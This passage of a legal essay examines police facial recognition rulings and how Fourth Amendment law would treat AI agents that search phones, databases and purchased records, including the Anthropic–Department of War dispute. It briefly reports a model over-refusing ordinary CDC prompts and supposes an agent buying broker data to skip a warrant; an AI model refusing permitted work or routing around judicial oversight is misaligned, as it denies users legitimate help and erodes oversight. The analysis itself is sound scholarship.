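London's Metropolitan Police wrote a more detailed policy, and two people challenged it. One was Shaun Thompson, a community worker. In February 2024 the software had mistaken him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The other was Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. She argued that the cameras deter people from protesting.

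Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their challenge to the police's camera policy in April 2026. According to the summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also limits who may go on a watchlist and requires senior approval. The judges found that these rules prevented arbitrary decisions.

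According to Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, police define crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and selecting those with crime rates in the top quarter of each police district. Because this standard is relative, about a quarter of the hexagons would qualify however far crime fell. The rule is clear and people can foresee how it works, but it does not show that cameras are needed in any of those places.

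The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the scanning was necessary or proportionate, and they did not pursue the issue of racial bias, which had helped Bridges. The judges declined to consider permanently installed cameras, calling the issue speculative, although police had started a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, in October 2025. A court following the German approach would have asked whether the policy permitted permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

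In November the UK government announced a law specific to police facial recognition, a code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests in six months and that crime in the area fell 10.5 percent from the year before. Without a comparison area, that fall may have had other causes. At the Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, so most of the stops apparently found nothing wrong.

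### Whether procedure legitimizes mass scanning

| Ruling | Main fault the judges found | What happened to the practice |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridges* (2020) | Too much discretion over people and places | Police adopted tighter policies and expanded it |
| *Big Brother Watch* (2021) | No independent approval; weak control of selectors | Britain had already replaced the law and kept bulk interception |
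| *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | None, if countries read the directive narrowly | Screening continued within limits |
| Hesse and Hamburg (2023) | No adequate threshold | Both states passed new laws |
| *Thompson and Carlo* (2026) | None | Police kept their policy |

Critics can point to the last column. In a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch*, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque warned that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe." He thought his colleagues had approved bulk systems by explaining which safeguards they needed. Rohrbach (2026) similarly argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the German drafts do not stop officers from searching all the data to find one item.

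The criticism fits the London case best, because when a court asks only whether rules are clear, police can satisfy it by writing clear rules for scanning large numbers of people. It fits the German rulings less well. They require specific facts pointing to a serious danger, which excludes many uses no matter how carefully police document them. Better paperwork also cannot satisfy the EU's ban on self-learning criteria.

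No European ruling discussed here is as strict as the Fifth Circuit's categorical ban on geofence warrants. But the Fifth Circuit still admitted the evidence in that case, and in most of the United States police can scan license plates without showing any reason. European courts do not reliably exclude unlawfully obtained evidence either. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found that police had violated a man's privacy with a hidden listening device, but held that his trial was fair even though the recording was the main evidence against him.

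The clearest advantage of the European cases is that they came early. The Bavarian driver had never been stopped, and Hamburg's police had never run the analysis that their law allowed, yet both challenges led judges to set limits that applied to everyone. Americans can sometimes sue in advance too, as drivers in Norfolk and activists in Baltimore did, but most American rulings came after police had used a technique on someone who then faced trial.

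## What the existing rules would say about an AI agent

No American court appears to have ruled yet on a search by an AI agent. But police, border and immigration agencies already use AI for parts of their searches, and rulings on older software cover most of what an agent would do.

### AI that agencies use now

According to the Congressional Research Service, one maker of license-plate cameras lets police officers type a description of a vehicle, such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back," and its software looks for matching pictures.

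Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses facial recognition. According to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), it plans to share its tool with thousands of local police officers. ICE also keeps records in software from Palantir. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine that show how ICE's data on a person can reach the border agency, CBP, and be used in its screening. Someone with an ICE file might therefore attract more attention at an airport, where officers need no suspicion to scroll through a phone. Security Boulevard's *Mass Data, Mass Surveillance, and the Erosion of Particularity* (2026) reports allegations by civil liberties groups that agents in Minneapolis recorded people observing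 them and used the data to approach those people elsewhere.

Border Patrol goes further and uses data to choose whom to stop. As Cushing recounts on Techdirt, the news site 404 Media found that special units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. The Fourth Amendment might permit every step. Under the 1976 *Miller* decision, a depositor has no protected interest in bank records, and in *Whren v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court let officers stop a car for any traffic violation, whatever their real reason. If the police report mentions only the violation, the driver may never learn that an analysis of bank records led to the stop.

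Judges have raised this problem but have not ruled on it. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal trial judge who wrote that linking license plate images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, could at some point turn lawful camera use into a search, and then asked, "But when?" In a pole-camera case, a federal appeals court similarly warned about combining footage with facial recognition or AI to build "a far more comprehensive portrait of an individual's life."

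### A contract that went further than the law

A company that sells an AI model can try to restrict by contract uses that courts have not ruled on. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, tried this with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

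The surveillance restriction mattered because much large-scale surveillance is probably lawful. Anthropic argued that this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, it said, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the Department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

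The two sides seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance." If the term covers only what courts have forbidden, the restriction would not have limited the Department any further. If it includes running a model over purchased records, the Department would have given up something its own intelligence agency believed it could do without a warrant.

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for vendors that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, said in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy that Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses prompted the formal designation.

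Anthropic challenged the government under two statutes in two courts, with opposite results. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though the Department remained free to choose another vendor. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree. The lawsuits concern how the government treated Anthropic, so they are unlikely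 to settle whether the surveillance would be lawful.

OpenAI accepted a Department of War contract "for all lawful purposes." Days later the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including surveillance with purchased data, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The clause, as printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), prohibits "intentionally" using the system this way and defines the prohibited conduct as "deliberate" tracking or monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that those two words could greatly weaken the ban. The digital rights group EFF objects that agencies often rely on data about Americans that they collected incidentally. If an agent read thousands of Americans' messages while looking for a foreigner, the Department could say it had not deliberately monitored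 any of them.

These limits also depend on the customer to follow them. The California court found that Anthropic's policy for the Department was "a purely contractual limit," which the company could not enforce technically. Anthropic also could not see directly how the Department used the model. The government's version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring could not block anything. A defendant would gain little by proving that an agency had broken such a contract, because judges exclude evidence mainly for constitutional violations.

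### One investigation, step by step

Suppose detectives have broken up a drug ring and seized one dealer's phone. An officer asks an AI agent to find out who supplied the ring and gives it a copy of the phone's data and the department's logins. The agent buys records, queries police databases, reads the phone's data and ranks possible suppliers.

| What the agent does | Does the Fourth Amendment require a warrant? | Main ruling | Where courts disagree |
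|---|---|---|---|
| Buys phone location records from a broker | Probably not, although police who compel a company to hand them over need one | *Chatrie* | Whether buying can be a search |
| Requests bank records | No, a subpoena is enough | *Miller* (1976) | How far *Chatrie* weakens the reasoning |
| Looks up cars in a plate database | It depends on the court | *Kyle* (yes), *Porter* (no) | Appeals are pending |
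| Searches the department's own case files | Generally no | The evidence-locker rule | *Hasbajrami* treats queries of intercepted messages separately |
| Reads the seized phone | Yes | *Riley* | How closely the search must follow the crime in the warrant |
| Ranks the suspects | No | None | Whether combining lawful records can be a search |

The officer named a goal but no sources, so the agent's choice of source determines whether a judge is involved. The agent could ask the officer to get a warrant for a phone company's location records, or it could buy similar records from a broker within minutes. An agent set to finish quickly would tend to buy them.

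The agent might also look for the suspects' conversations with chatbots. In September 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two prompts he had given ChatGPT, one asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered them. The Congressional Research Service cites the warrant as a possible reverse warrant for chatbot records. As of May 2026, no federal court seemed to have decided whether people can expect privacy in such conversations. *Chatrie* has since made it easier to argue that they can.

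At the database step, an agent differs from an officer mostly in how many queries it can run. An officer might look up five names from the dealer's phone, while an agent could look up all 300 contacts in ten databases, making 3,000 queries, most of them about relatives, friends and coworkers. Under the evidence-locker rule, none of those queries needs a justification. Under the approach Judge Lynch took to intercepted messages in *Hasbajrami*, each query would have to be reasonable, and the officer would have trouble justifying the agent's search for someone like the dealer's dentist.

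A warrant to search the phone for evidence of drug dealing would cover messages to a supplier. It would not cover a search for other crimes, at least in courts that follow the Michigan decision in *Hughes*. In *Schlingloff*, the analyst had to tick a box before his software would look for abuse images. A language model can recognize signs of tax fraud or unlawful immigration status in any message it reads, without a special setting. If the officer's instructions ask for "anything suspicious," the officer has in effect ordered a search for every kind of wrongdoing, and the police could hardly describe what it finds as an accidental plain-view discovery.

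Existing law covers the ranking itself least. Unless a court accepts the mosaic theory, analyzing records that police lawfully hold is not a search. The German judges who ruled on Palantir's software would have treated the ranking as a new interference that needs its own justification, because it makes a suspect of someone whom no single record pointed to. In the United States, the ranking would probably matter only when police acted on it by arresting someone or applying for a warrant.

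### Whether reading by a model counts

Suppose a phone holds 50,000 messages and an AI agent shows an officer 12 of them. Under Kerr's test, a search extends only to what a person learns, directly or by implication. Kerr applies this test to AI queries, geofences and tower dumps, and he would measure the search mainly by the filter setting.

An agent makes that setting hard to identify. In *Chatrie*, the police chose the circle and the hour, so a judge could see both. Here the officer chose only a goal, and the agent creates filters as it works and drops those that fail. If the goal counts as the filter, "find the supplier" permits almost any search. If the agent's queries count, a judge can't learn the scope of the search until afterwards.

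Kerr's test also covers more with a model than with a geofence. The fact that a phone was outside a circle reveals almost nothing about its owner. But if the agent reports that nobody else in the dealer's messages seems to be involved in drugs, the officer learns something about everyone in them. A summary can also reveal what thousands of messages mean without quoting any of them. By Kerr's reasoning, asking an agent to summarize someone's political views would be a very broad search, even if the answer were one sentence.

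Some scholars think that whether a search occurred should not depend entirely on what a person sees. Emily Berman argued in *When Database Queries Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2017) that some queries of data the government already holds should count as searches. Matthew Tokson's argument could support either side. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), he argued that people should keep their privacy in information that only a company's automated systems have handled, which would undo the reasoning about switching equipment in *Smith v. Maryland*. But if a company's automated systems don't reduce privacy by reading information, the government can argue that its own don't either.

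One way to resolve this is to ask whom the software is reading for. A phone company's switch uses a number to connect a call, while the officer's AI agent reads messages to decide whom the police should investigate. Suppose the officer had asked a retired colleague to read all 50,000 messages and pass on the 12 that mattered. The colleague would be acting for the government, and courts would count everything he read as searched. Kerr could reply that the colleague now knows the dealer's secrets and a program does not. That reply is weaker if the agent keeps notes, adds names to a database or starts another investigation based on what it read.

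The review *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* also criticizes Kerr for overlooking surveillance outside criminal investigations and surveillance that police tend to hide from judges. The Border Patrol units fit both descriptions. A rule about what officers see would need some way to apply to decisions that no court reviews.

This disagreement matters little for the dealer's phone, because the police need a warrant anyway. It matters much more if an agency runs a model over a whole city's records. That could be a small search under Kerr's test but would be an unlawful general search under the Fifth Circuit's approach to geofences.

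### Files that only a classifier has flagged

A hash match depends on a person having once looked at a copy of the file, but an AI classifier can flag a new picture that nobody has seen. Newsom left that situation open in a footnote in *Brillhart*. His reasoning gives police little help with a new picture, because it relies on someone having already reached a conclusion about the file. He wrote that Google had used a computer to save one person "the trouble of having to confirm" what another had already concluded.

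The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in Gasper's case gives police more support. Wallentine, in *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?*, reads it as holding that the private search doctrine depends on what the search revealed and does not require a person to have viewed the material. But the court relied on the "virtual certainty" police had because Snapchat had matched Gasper's video against known material, whereas a classifier gives a probability.

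The probability that a flagged picture is illegal depends on how rare illegal pictures are. Suppose users upload ten million photographs, 100 of them illegal, and a classifier catches 95 of those. If it also flags one lawful picture in 10,000, it will produce about 1,000 false flags, and only about 9 percent of all its flags will be right. If it flags one lawful picture in a million, it will produce about ten false flags, and about 90 percent of all its flags will be right. Even then, an officer who opened every flagged file would see a private, lawful photograph about one time in ten. Many of those might be family pictures of children, the lawful pictures that the software is most likely to misclassify.

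The comparison with the film boxes in *Walter* fits classifiers well, though it fits hashes badly. A classifier's output describes what a file probably contains, as the labels on the boxes did, and the Supreme Court did not let agents watch the films based on those labels. Police should therefore need a warrant to open a file that only a classifier has flagged. Wallentine, a former police chief, already advises officers to get one whenever only a computer has identified a file.

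### Whether a model's output can supply probable cause

An officer who applies for that warrant must show probable cause, and the evidence may consist mainly of the software's output. The closest Supreme Court decision is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which concerned a drug-detection dog. An officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired license plate and saw that Harris was nervous and had an open can of beer. The officer's dog, Aldo, signaled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door. The officer found no drugs that Aldo had been trained to detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. On a later stop, Aldo alerted to the same truck, and the officer found nothing of interest.

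Florida's highest court ruled that prosecutors needed records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Kagan wrote that if a genuine organization has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a judge can presume that its alert supplies probable cause. The defendant may challenge the tests or show that the dog was unreliable in the particular case. Kagan distrusted field records because the drugs a dog misses usually go undiscovered, and an apparent false alarm may come from drugs that were there earlier.

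Prosecutors could argue that a tested model deserves the same presumption, but the analogy fails when police use the model to choose the suspect. Suppose a dog detects drugs in 90 percent of the cars that contain them and wrongly alerts to 5 percent of the rest. If officers use it only on suspicious cars, a quarter of which contain drugs, about 86 percent of its alerts will be right. If they walk the same certified dog past every parked car in a city, and one in 200 contains drugs, about 8 percent will be right. Aldo sniffed a truck whose driver already looked nervous, but an agent that ranks everyone in a database is more like the dog that sniffs every parked car.

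Police have missed that difference when using facial recognition. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched store video to his old driver's license photograph and a security contractor picked him out of a photo lineup. The contractor had not seen the theft, only the video. Williams was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody. The software had searched for the face most like the thief's, so its most likely mistake was to pick an innocent man who resembled him, and the lineup repeated that mistake. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based solely on a facial recognition result or a lineup that directly followed one.

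Error rates also differ between groups. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests face recognition software, found that many programs comparing two photographs gave false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A single accuracy figure in a warrant application would not show this difference. A model that ranks drug suspects could have a similar fault if it learned from past arrests, which partly reflect where police chose to look.

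Judges could still accept an agent's work when it leads to evidence they can assess for themselves. If the agent finds 12 messages arranging deliveries, the messages may supply probable cause, and the judge doesn't need the agent's ranking. But if the application contains only the agent's rating that a man is 94 percent likely to be the supplier, the judge has to trust the score without seeing the evidence for it. A sensible test would be to remove the score and ask whether the remaining facts are enough for probable cause.

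### Who swears to the reasoning

The Fourth Amendment requires a sworn statement to support a warrant. Software cannot take an oath, so an officer signs the affidavit, but the officer may not know why the agent chose one suspect over another. The Supreme Court wrote in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) that a magistrate may not simply ratify other people's bare conclusions, so an affidavit that only repeated the agent's answer should fail.

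An affidavit that contains a convincing falsehood is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent attributes a message to the wrong contact and the officer copies the error. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can attack a false statement in an affidavit only if the officer made it knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. An officer who trusted the agent might therefore be better protected than one who knew they had read the messages carelessly, unless courts treat unchecked copying as reckless.

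Police often act on a colleague's information. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), officers arrested a man because of a sheriff's radio bulletin. The Supreme Court held that the officers could assume the sheriff had probable cause, but that the arrest was unlawful because he did not. If an AI agent issues the alert, there may be no officer whose grounds a judge can examine. Courts could apply the same principle by requiring the agent's underlying records to show probable cause, whatever the arresting officer believed.

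Even if a search were unlawful, courts could still admit the evidence under the good-faith exception. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), police arrested a man because a computer still listed a warrant that a court had canceled, and the Supreme Court admitted the marijuana they found. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Court voted five to four to extend the exception to a mistake in a police database, because the error was careless but isolated. These decisions suggest that officers may usually rely on software.

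The good-faith exception also has a limit. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, concurring in *Evans*, wrote that police could not reasonably rely on a system that had no means of ensuring its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests. The majority in *Herring* said evidence might be excluded if police had been reckless in maintaining their records. A department that never tested its agent, or kept using it after several wrongful arrests, would fit that description. But a defendant would need evidence of the agent's other mistakes, and police would hold most of it.

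### Warrants, logs and refusals

Judges could reduce some of these difficulties by approving limits on an agent's work in advance. For the drug ring, a warrant could specify the crime, the phone, the period and the databases the agent may query, and require the officer to return to the judge before the agent investigates anyone new. The judge would not need to approve keywords, so this avoids much of Kerr's objection to detailed conditions on computer searches. An agent can prepare a new application in minutes, so returning to the judge would be easier than it is now, even if officers cannot predict where an investigation will lead.

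Such warrants would have no effect on the steps that need no warrant. Unless courts extend *Kyle* or legislatures act, the officer could leave the purchased records and the case files out of the application. Limits are also hard to set once the police hold a huge collection. A Security Boulevard article by a lawyer for the journalist Timothy Burke warns that the government could claim it doesn't need to know in advance what it is looking for, because algorithms will find patterns later. The article cites Burke's case, in which the government seized and reviewed more than 100 terabytes of data, as an example of such bulk seizures.

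Complete logs would help judges review a search afterward. An agent can record every query, every file it opened and every result, which officers who scroll through a phone rarely do. The log would also help if one step of the search proved unlawful. Courts generally exclude evidence that police derived from an unlawful search, and a ranking built from six sources would then mix lawful and unlawful data. With the log, an expert could run the agent again without the unlawful records and see whether the same suspect still ranked first, a test that is impossible with a detective who has already read them. This would work only if the department had kept the same version of the model, and it might take many runs, because an agent does not always give the same answer twice.

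A log creates privacy risks because it copies private material about everyone the agent checked. It is also a more reliable record of what the agent did than of why. An agent's written explanation for a ranking may not match the process that produced it, so judges would do better to rely on the records the agent retrieved than on its explanation of them.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* proposes that courts consider whether a "human in the loop" took part when police used AI against someone, and whether civilians meaningfully oversee the program. These safeguards would have helped Williams only if the person in the loop had evidence besides the software's answer, because a reviewer who sees only that answer can do little more than approve it.

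Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have argued for another approach, "law-following" AI agents that would refuse to break the law even when instructed to. This is attractive in clear cases. Such an agent could refuse every time to search a seized phone without a warrant, as a conscientious officer would.

Much of this law is unclear, however. An agent in Tulsa and one in Alabama would face conflicting federal rulings on the same license plate database. An agent that always refused in doubtful cases would block lawful police work. In one example of a model refusing too much, from the California court's account of the Anthropic dispute, Claude's ordinary commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and the agency arranged suitable access. An agent that always complied in doubtful cases would add little protection. It might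 even strengthen an officer's claim of good faith, because the officer could testify that the software had checked the law. Judges could prevent that by treating the agent's legal opinion as the police's own judgment, which did not support a good-faith claim in *Crist*.

An agent unsure whether a search is legal would do best to stop, tell the officer that courts disagree, and suggest asking a judge. Even an agent that did this perfectly would permit whatever the law permits, including large-scale analysis of purchased records. The Department and Anthropic disagreed on this point. Hegseth told the company that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. His objection has some force when a private company sets limits on a government, but not when a legislature does.

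### Narrower searches, and more of them

An agent could make searches less intrusive. It could go through the dealer's 50,000 messages and show the officer only the 12 about supplies, leaving the dealer's medical appointments and arguments with his wife unread. No officer could do this by hand. The *Hughes* court reasoned that software able to find drug-related messages removed the need to read everything else, and a capable agent would strengthen that reasoning. Courts might eventually find it unreasonable for police to read a whole phone by hand.

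However, police search more when each search takes less work. The number of geofence warrants sent to Google rose more than tenfold from 2018 to 2020, although each one required a judge's signature. The increase could be much larger where police need no signature. Suppose an analyst investigates 100 people a year and reads all 2,000 records the department has on each, for a total of 200,000. An agent could check all 50,000 residents of the town and show the analyst three records on each, for a total of 150,000. The analyst would see a quarter fewer records, but the police would have investigated 500 times as many people.

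The town's residents have more privacy than before by Kerr's measure. Most of them would probably disagree, because the police might now stop or question any of them over a pattern the agent found. Residents used to be protected because an analyst's time was expensive, which limited the police to people they had some reason to investigate. Requiring suspicion before an agent looks up a named person would restore part of that protection and still let the agent search narrowly once the police had a reason.

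Courts are badly placed to control the number of searches, because each defendant challenges only the search in his own case, and the people an agent checked and cleared will never appear in court. Legislatures can regulate the total, and they could require departments to publish how many people their agents looked up and how many of those searches led to charges, much as ODNI publishes counts of the FBI's queries. The Congressional Research Service notes that some federal judges have suggested that Congress pass new privacy laws, and that Congress has done so before, when it protected stored messages and journalists' materials beyond what the Fourth Amendment required.
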